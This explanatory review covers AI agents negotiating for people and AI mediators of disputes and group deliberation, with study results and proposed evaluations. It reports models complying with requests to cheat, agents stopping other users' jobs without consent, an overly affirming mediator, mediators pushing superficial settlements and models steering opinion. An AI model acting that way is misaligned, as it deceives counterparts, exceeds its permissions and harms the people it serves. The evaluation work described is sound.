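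About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write a rule telling a machine what to report for each number, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the machine, about half chose honest examples. Another group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues think that vague controls make cheating easier because people never have to state the lie explicitly.

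When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. So telling a bargaining agent "Get me the best price you can" may not invite the same behavior, even though that is also a vague goal. The larger difference between people and machines was in how they responded to requests to cheat. About half of the human agents who received such a request fully refused, although they would have earned money by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far more likely to comply.

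Köbis and colleagues reduced models' compliance with requests to cheat by adding warnings to the prompt, but usually couldn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, which is hard to apply widely because someone has to anticipate each kind. These results may not carry over to current bargaining agents, because newer models may refuse more often and a die-roll report has no counterpart who could check it or lose a sale because of it. To test a bargaining agent, an evaluator could run one negotiation with an honest brief, one with a vague demand for profit and one with an explicit request to lie, then count the false claims in each.

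Delegation can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more prosocial behavior in a game where group members must contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. The effect may therefore depend on whether delegating hides a selfish choice or commits the principal to a generous one in advance.

### When everyone has an agent

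Even honest and loyal agents can produce a bad result together. Suppose four researchers, each represented by an agent, share a computing budget of 100 units. Each researcher has an urgent job worth 10 points and a routine job worth 3, and every job needs 25 units. Running the four urgent jobs would use the whole budget and produce 40 points. But an agent that acts early can run both of its researcher's jobs and earn 13 points instead of 10. If the first two agents do this, they use up the budget, the total falls to 26 points, and the other two researchers get nothing.

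Each early agent did the best it could for its own principal. But if every researcher is equally likely to have one of the first two agents, each can expect only 6.5 points, compared with 10 if all the agents run only the urgent jobs. In this social dilemma, all four researchers would therefore prefer, before knowing the order, that every agent show restraint.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied real models in situations like this. In one version of each task, every user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In another, a single agent served all the users. The tasks were sharing a computing budget, getting software changes approved before a deadline, finding urgent appointments in a full clinic, and placing group orders or bookings. The table shows average results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible value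 for the first two tasks and as a success rate for the clinic task.

| Task | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

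Excessive loyalty explains only part of this. Many agents failed their own principals by doing nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't use it. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed to help.

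In the group bookings, much of the trouble came from timing. Another agent had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had reached that agent's working context by the time it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message had arrived, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent from those users' agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have rewarded agents for interfering.

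Paliskara and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the results were spread, using the *Jain index*:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)]

Here xᵢ is what user i gets and n is the number of users. In the example with four researchers, J is 1 if each gets 10 points and 0.5 if two get 13 and two get nothing. Like any measure of equality, the index has to be read alongside the total.

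The researchers designed the scenarios so that users competed for something scarce, so the results don't show that separate agents do worse at everything. Models judged whether agents had consented to interference, and the researchers didn't check those judgments against people's. The main scores are more reliable because software calculated them from what happened.

### Approval, limits, disclosure and shared agents

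The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask the person for approval before it closes a deal. This would probably have stopped the agents from buying the second snowboard and the $900 iPhone. It would help less against a stronger counterpart, because participants in Project Deal rated the weaker agent's deals about as fair as the stronger agent's. People may also stop reading the requests. The programmer Simon Willison argues that this already happens with coding agents, whose users tire of clicking "OK" every few steps.

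An agent would burden its principal less if it asked only about the final terms of larger purchases and showed the usual price next to them. An evaluator could test such a system by mixing bad deals with good ones and counting how many bad ones people reject, both at the start of a session and after an hour.

Spending limits need less attention from the principal. If payment software blocks any purchase above $500, the agent can't spend $900, whatever it agrees to. But a limit doesn't ensure a good price, and the buyers with large budgets bargained less when they knew how much they could spend. A developer could give the agent only a target price and keep the ceiling in the payment software, so that the agent couldn't leak the ceiling or treat it as a goal. But the agent might then agree to a price that the software rejects, so the counterpart should know that no deal is final until the payment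 clears.

A limit on selling prices is just as important for a business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran an office shop, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Software that blocked sales below cost would have prevented this, although a shop sometimes has a good reason to sell old stock at a loss.

Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the budget study, told Stanford HAI that companies should be more open about their use of AI. Someone who knew that a seller had a much stronger agent could ask for a fixed price or shop elsewhere. Knowing this wouldn't help a person who couldn't afford a better agent and had no other seller.

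Disclosing a principal's preferences is riskier. Ben's agent has to mention the shelving, but not that he would pay $8,600 for the whole package. A sensible default is to reveal which issues matter and conceal the worst acceptable price. The laboratory results on full information are a reason to test this default with each model and type of negotiation.

Replacing open-ended haggling with auctions could also reduce a stronger agent's advantage. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that agent markets could increase inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Persuasive skill would matter less in an auction with simple rules, but wealthier bidders could still outbid others, and every agent would still need to know what its principal wanted.

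A shared agent did best in most of the comparisons by Paliskara and colleagues, but it can't act solely for any one person. In the computing example, it would raise the total from 26 points to 40, but the two researchers whose agents would have acted first would each get 10 points instead of 13. They might accept that if they shared an employer or expected their agents to act last next time. Ana and Ben have less reason to trust one agent with both their limits, unless it acts as a neutral third party.

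Shared rules can provide some of the same benefits while letting people keep their own agents. Paliskara and colleagues told clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending a call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both higher than for a single agent without these instructions. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honored the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without any change. Letting only a designated lead agent pay made almost no difference.

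These remedies worked because someone understood the cause of the failure and could impose a rule on every agent. A clinic or a company whose employees share a budget can do that. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A buyer's agent on one platform and a seller's agent on another could then each follow its platform's rules and still have no agreed way to correct a bad deal.

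## AI systems as mediators between people

A dispute mediator is a neutral third party that helps people in conflict reach an agreement but, unlike a judge, can't impose one. (The game-theoretic mediators in CoopEval differ because they make moves for the players.) MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) presents a framework by the negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, in which AI can work in front of, beside, behind or between the parties. A mediator works between them and owes both the same care, so an evaluator can't score it by what one side gains.

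### From the steps of mediation to tests

Suppose Ana sells Ben a van and its gearbox fails a week later. A mediator often starts by meeting each side privately, in what is called a *caucus*. Ben's position is that Ana should pay $1,000 for the repair. His interest, the reason behind the demand, may be that he needs a working van by Monday. Ana refuses to pay, perhaps mainly because she resents being called a liar.

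When the two talk directly, the mediator has to decide when to speak and when to leave them alone. It may reframe "you sold me a wreck" as a question about who should pay for a fault that appeared after the sale. It can then propose terms, for example that Ana's mechanic repairs the van this week and she pays half. Finally, it writes down what they have agreed. An evaluator can test each step:

| Step | Possible test |
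|---|---|
| Hear each side | Does each party accept the mediator's summary of what they said? |
| Find interests | Does the mediator's list of a party's priorities match the party's private ranking? |
| Choose when to speak | Does the dispute go better than when the mediator stays silent? |
| Reframe | Are the replies calmer, and is the complaint still recognizable? |
| Propose | What does each side gain over its fallback? |
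| Record the agreement | Do the written terms match what both accepted, and do both keep to them? |

### Private preparation

Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested the first two steps in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for 8 to 10 minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. Both increased the students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error 36% smaller than the professionals'.

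But the system was too agreeable. It affirmed what the student said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. Students who talked to it then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a person rated them as less important (−0.36). A mediator that privately tells each party their demands are reasonable may make the parties harder to reconcile. In a second study, new prompts cut the affirmation rate to 16.8%. The students never negotiated, so the experiment can't show how either the better inferences or the change in how important students considered the issues would have affected an agreement.

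### Choosing when to speak

*CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models ten-turn conversations in which people from different cultures come into conflict, and asked at which turn a mediator should step in. The correct answer was always one of six turns, so guessing among those would be right 17% of the time. The models were right 11% to 36% of the time, and tended to favor certain positions in the conversation regardless of what people said. Further training on similar conversations raised the accuracy of three open models above 91%.

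These results are weak evidence about current models, because the six tested were small or old. The test's standard for good timing is also narrow. A language model wrote the conversations and was instructed to start the conflict at a chosen turn, and intervening counted as correct only at that turn. A human mediator might reasonably wait to see whether the two parties could resolve it themselves.

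In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) judged interventions by what happened afterwards. They used six exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing all the parties. Another model estimated how far the parties agreed on each topic as the talks went on. The table shows how much agreement rose, in percentage points, between the first ten turns and the last ten. The "social" mediator had instructions based on mediation theory, while the basic one had simple prompts.

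| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator helped most when the parties were competing. When the parties were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because the mediators interrupted parties who were settling the easy topics first. Without the first column, an evaluator would have credited the mediators with progress that the parties could have made alone. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

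A model judge also rated how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with the change in agreement over the next few turns. Liu and colleagues note that a good mediator may bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. That is plausible, but it means neither a well-rated message nor a quick rise in agreement is enough to show that a mediator helped.

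### Choosing what to say

Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes of four messages each. The first task was to choose up to three of 13 types of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Evaluators compared the choices without knowing who had made them. They preferred the model's in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and rated the two about equal in 9. The model's choices were therefore rated at least as good as the human's in 62% of disputes, but the human's were rated at least as good as the model's in 56%.

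The second task was to write the message, using the types the human had chosen. The model did better here. Its messages were rated as good as or better than the human's in 84% of cases, and better in 60%. The human writers more often misunderstood the dispute, said who was at fault or pushed a specific solution. But none of the writers or evaluators had experience as mediators, and the writers were the researchers themselves.

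In one mediation example, Party A asked Party B to delete a photo of A from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete it because keeping it up without consent was illegal. The model suggested that B post a different picture that both found funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, which is friendlier and more neutral but doesn't clearly ask B to remove the original photo. Evaluators should therefore check whether a message addresses each party's request, as well as its tone.

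### A live dispute with a human party

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in the KODIS dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. Each dispute had no mediator, another online worker as mediator, or an AI mediator. In the AI version, a small GPT-5 model rated the need to intervene after each message, and a larger one wrote the intervention if the rating was above 7 out of 10.

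The AI mediator didn't clearly prevent breakdowns. People walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The AI did seem to calm people. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after it spoke, but didn't fall significantly after a human mediator intervened. Because people may calm down without help, Hale and Gratch also had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the unmediated disputes, and found no significant fall after those points either.

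The AI also made more concrete suggestions. It proposed a trade-off 38% of the times it could speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who sometimes said only that both sides would have to compromise. When the parties' priorities left more room for trades, sellers scored higher with the AI than with a human mediator. The evidence for a larger joint gain fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

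The human mediators were untrained, so the study doesn't show that AI outperforms professionals. Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each party gave each issue, which a real mediator would have to find out. Only the seller was human, so the study can't show whether the AI could calm two angry people at once.

### How the Habermas Machine finds a group statement

Mediation can also help a group with different political views say what it agrees on. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

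Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then rank the best drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank revised statements, and the members vote again.

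The voting rule must handle nearly identical drafts. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age and two want to keep it at 18. If there are three similar drafts for lowering it, each supporter may prefer a different one. If only first choices count, each of those drafts then gets one vote, and the draft for keeping the age at 18 wins with two, although most members like it least. The Habermas Machine uses a rule with *independence of clones*, which means that adding near-copies of a draft can't split its support in this way.

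In 75 groups, the system competed with a trained participant who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human mediators didn't get to revise theirs after criticism. Outside readers found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better as fair summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. Part of the system's advantage may therefore come from better writing.

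Taking part also changed opinions. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This shift did not occur when people only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar changes in rounds that the human mediator won, so the process may matter more than whether a human or an AI runs it.

### Acceptable wording or real agreement

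*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that these results can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who were given wording vague enough for everyone to accept. An evaluator could check by asking each member separately what the statement implies for a specific case. If everyone endorses "young people deserve a say" but disagrees on whether 16-year-olds should vote, the statement has only hidden the disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, that a system designed to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views through discussion.

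Minorities are the most likely to lose from vague wording. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions by comparing the texts mathematically. Minorities made up 29% of a group's members on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this holds only on average, so some groups' statements could still leave the minority out. A stricter test would be to give one member a specific objection, count how often the final statement mentions it, and ask that member whether the wording is fair.

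*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research in which models' summaries of opinions underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the input. An evaluator can detect the order effect by shuffling the opinions and running the system again. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a partial remedy for missing views: each person's AI agent can add a draft if it judges that an important position is absent. The draft must still win the vote, so a minority view may be considered and still be left out.

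An AI mediator can also steer a group in the direction of the model's bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when models from several developers drafted or improved texts on contested topics, they shifted the meaning in a consistent direction. A feature on X that explains posts leaned towards the anti-abortion side, which the paper traced to one part of X's instructions to the model.

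Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that the AI mediator steered opinions in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people. Opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Groups whose statements leaned further to one side were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is some evidence against steering. But if the model had slanted its statements equally in every group, comparing groups wouldn't have revealed it. A better test would randomly assign groups to mediators built on different models and compare their final opinions.

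### Favoritism, leaks and false summaries

Reading a mediator's messages can reveal biased language, but detecting subtler bias requires running the same dispute again with one detail changed. For example, the evaluator can swap the parties' names and keep the facts the same. If, over many runs, the mediator proposes that the seller pay an average of $600 when the seller is called Ana and $450 when the seller is called Ben, swapping the names has changed the average proposed payment by $150. The evaluator can also change who speaks first, or present one party's account in polished and then in clumsy prose.

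Exchanging roles is harder, because roles such as buyer and seller carry different duties. It works best in a symmetrical dispute, such as one between two neighbors who each complain about the other's noise. If the mediator consistently asks more of the neighbor who complained first, the evaluator has found a bias unrelated to the content of the complaints.

Suppose Ana tells the mediator privately that she would pay up to $700. The mediator would leak this by repeating it to Ben, but it could also leak it by immediately proposing $700. To test confidentiality, an evaluator can show a separate model everything Ben saw, ask it to guess Ana's limit, and check whether the guess is more accurate than one made without the mediator's messages. A mediator that uses a private limit to find a workable price will reveal some information about it, so the parties should agree beforehand on how the mediator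 may use what they say.

False summaries are easier to test, because each party can correct the mediator's account of what they said before the other side sees it. Tan and colleagues found no invented facts in the messages GPT-4o wrote for their 50 disputes, but with only 50 messages, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. In ProMediate, human checkers rejected 11% of a model's readings of what a party wanted and were unsure about another 5.5%. A mediator that misread people this often could base a proposal on something nobody said.

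### Pressure to settle

A mediator rewarded only for agreements has an incentive to push people into bad ones. Human mediators in Hale and Gratch's study earned a bonus only if the parties settled, though the bonus also grew with the joint gain. An AI mediator can also learn from its training to push people into bad agreements.

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI mediators with a test built from 972 real cases in Chinese books on mediation. Software turned the written accounts into dialogues, and language models played the parties. The researchers trained their own mediator partly on scores from a model that judged whether a dispute was resolved. This mediator had the highest success rate, 90.7%, but did less to improve the parties' attitudes than a differently prompted mediator with a success rate of 76.7%.

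Wei and colleagues found that some mediators reached "short-cut resolutions", superficial agreements that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. An evaluator can catch these by listing every claim at the start and then checking whether the party who made it got what they asked for, traded it for something, knowingly dropped it or never received an answer. The parties' attitudes alone aren't enough to judge an agreement, since a persuasive mediator could leave someone content with a poor deal.

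The test also needs disputes in which one party has a strong case. Suppose going to small-claims court would cost Ben $100 and almost certainly win him the full $1,000. A $500 settlement would then leave him $400 worse off than going to court. A good mediator would help him understand that alternative and accept his decision if he chose to leave.

Evaluators can also ask people whether they felt pressured to settle and whether the mediator was fair. Maricopa County Superior Court (2026) in Arizona surveyed settlement conferences run by temporary judges and reported that 88% of responses indicated the judge had not pressured them to settle, and 98% called the judge fair and impartial. Asking the same questions about an AI mediator would allow a rough comparison, although people can feel no pressure and still have misunderstood their options.

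Nearly all the evidence so far comes from invented disputes or simulated parties. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) started from real arguments on Reddit but used simulated users to judge how people might respond. No completed trial appears to have tested an AI mediator on people with something to lose in a real dispute.

### When one company's model advises both sides

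Ana and Ben might each ask the same chatbot for advice, then use a mediation service that runs on the same model. One danger is that the model could make both of them too optimistic. Suppose Ben is claiming $1,000 from Ana, going to small-claims court would cost each of them $100, and the chatbot tells each of them that they have a 70% chance of winning. Ben expects to come away with $600 (70% of $1,000, minus $100), so he rejects anything less. Ana expects to lose $400 (30% of $1,000, plus $100), so she won't pay more, and they can't settle. If both thought the chances were even, any payment between $400 and $600 would be acceptable to them.

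Lawyers already report something similar in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, saying that clients who use AI have unrealistic expectations about their claims, which makes cases harder to settle. A simple test is to give a model the same facts twice, once as Ana's adviser and once as Ben's, and add up the two chances of winning that it reports. The total should be 100%, but in the example it is 140%.

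The opposite danger is agreement that comes too easily. If the model is wrong about what a gearbox repair costs, both advisers and the mediator may repeat the error, and neither party gets an independent check. An evaluator can replace one of the three with another company's model and see whether the terms change. The evaluator should also tell Ben's adviser a secret, such as the lowest payment he would accept, and check whether the mediator's proposals then move towards that figure. If they do, information is passing between services the parties believed were separate.

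### Cost, accountability and the courts' response

The strongest argument for AI mediation is that many people would otherwise have no mediator. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* profiles Renee Jackson, a lawyer who founded Dyspute.ai to handle disputes over sums such as deposits and refunds, where a mediator can cost more than the amount at stake. The company's AI mediator, Adri, questions each side privately and then immediately proposes a settlement. The parties vote on it, make counteroffers and continue at their own pace. No human mediator could offer this service so cheaply.

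Even people who have a mediator may get less help than they need. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases and 61% in family cases. An AI system could hold these discussions with all the parties at once and leave the mediation itself to a person.

Many people seem to want a human involved in AI mediation. Dyspute.ai's first version, tested in 2025, was fully automated, and testers said they would be more comfortable with a human involved. The company rebuilt it so that a human mediator can see everything and step in. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, people hoped AI mediation would be cheaper, faster and more neutral, but some supported it only alongside a human. The parties can also hold a human supervisor responsible, provided the supervisor has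 time to read the cases. Jackson expects supervisors with hundreds of cases not to intervene in those that go smoothly, but a dispute can go smoothly because one party is giving in.

Senior judges and professional bodies have been cautious. In June 2026, India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, said that AI could help mediators but never replace them (Choudhury, 2026, *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator*). Kant accepted using AI to predict how a case would go in court, but not whether mediation would succeed, because that would require it to read human behavior. By that standard, systems that infer a party's emotions or willingness to compromise, such as Bergen and Kraus's, would also be questionable. Kant also raised privacy concerns and said that India's Supreme Court had published draft regulations on AI throughout the judicial system.

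Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports a warning about using AI for divorce decisions, which concerns advice to couples more than AI mediators. In CBA National Magazine's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (August 2026), Jason Ward argues that Canadian courts should host AI-assisted family mediation, since almost everything needed already exists except the will to do it.

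RSI, an organization that studies court mediation, describes a proposal to require thorough evaluation before anyone uses AI in the justice system, including at least trial runs on representative real-world data. Dyspute.ai's first pilots were only beginning to produce such data when Jackson spoke to Mediation Magazine. Useful results would include how many disputes ended in agreement, the terms of the settlements, and whether people kept to them.
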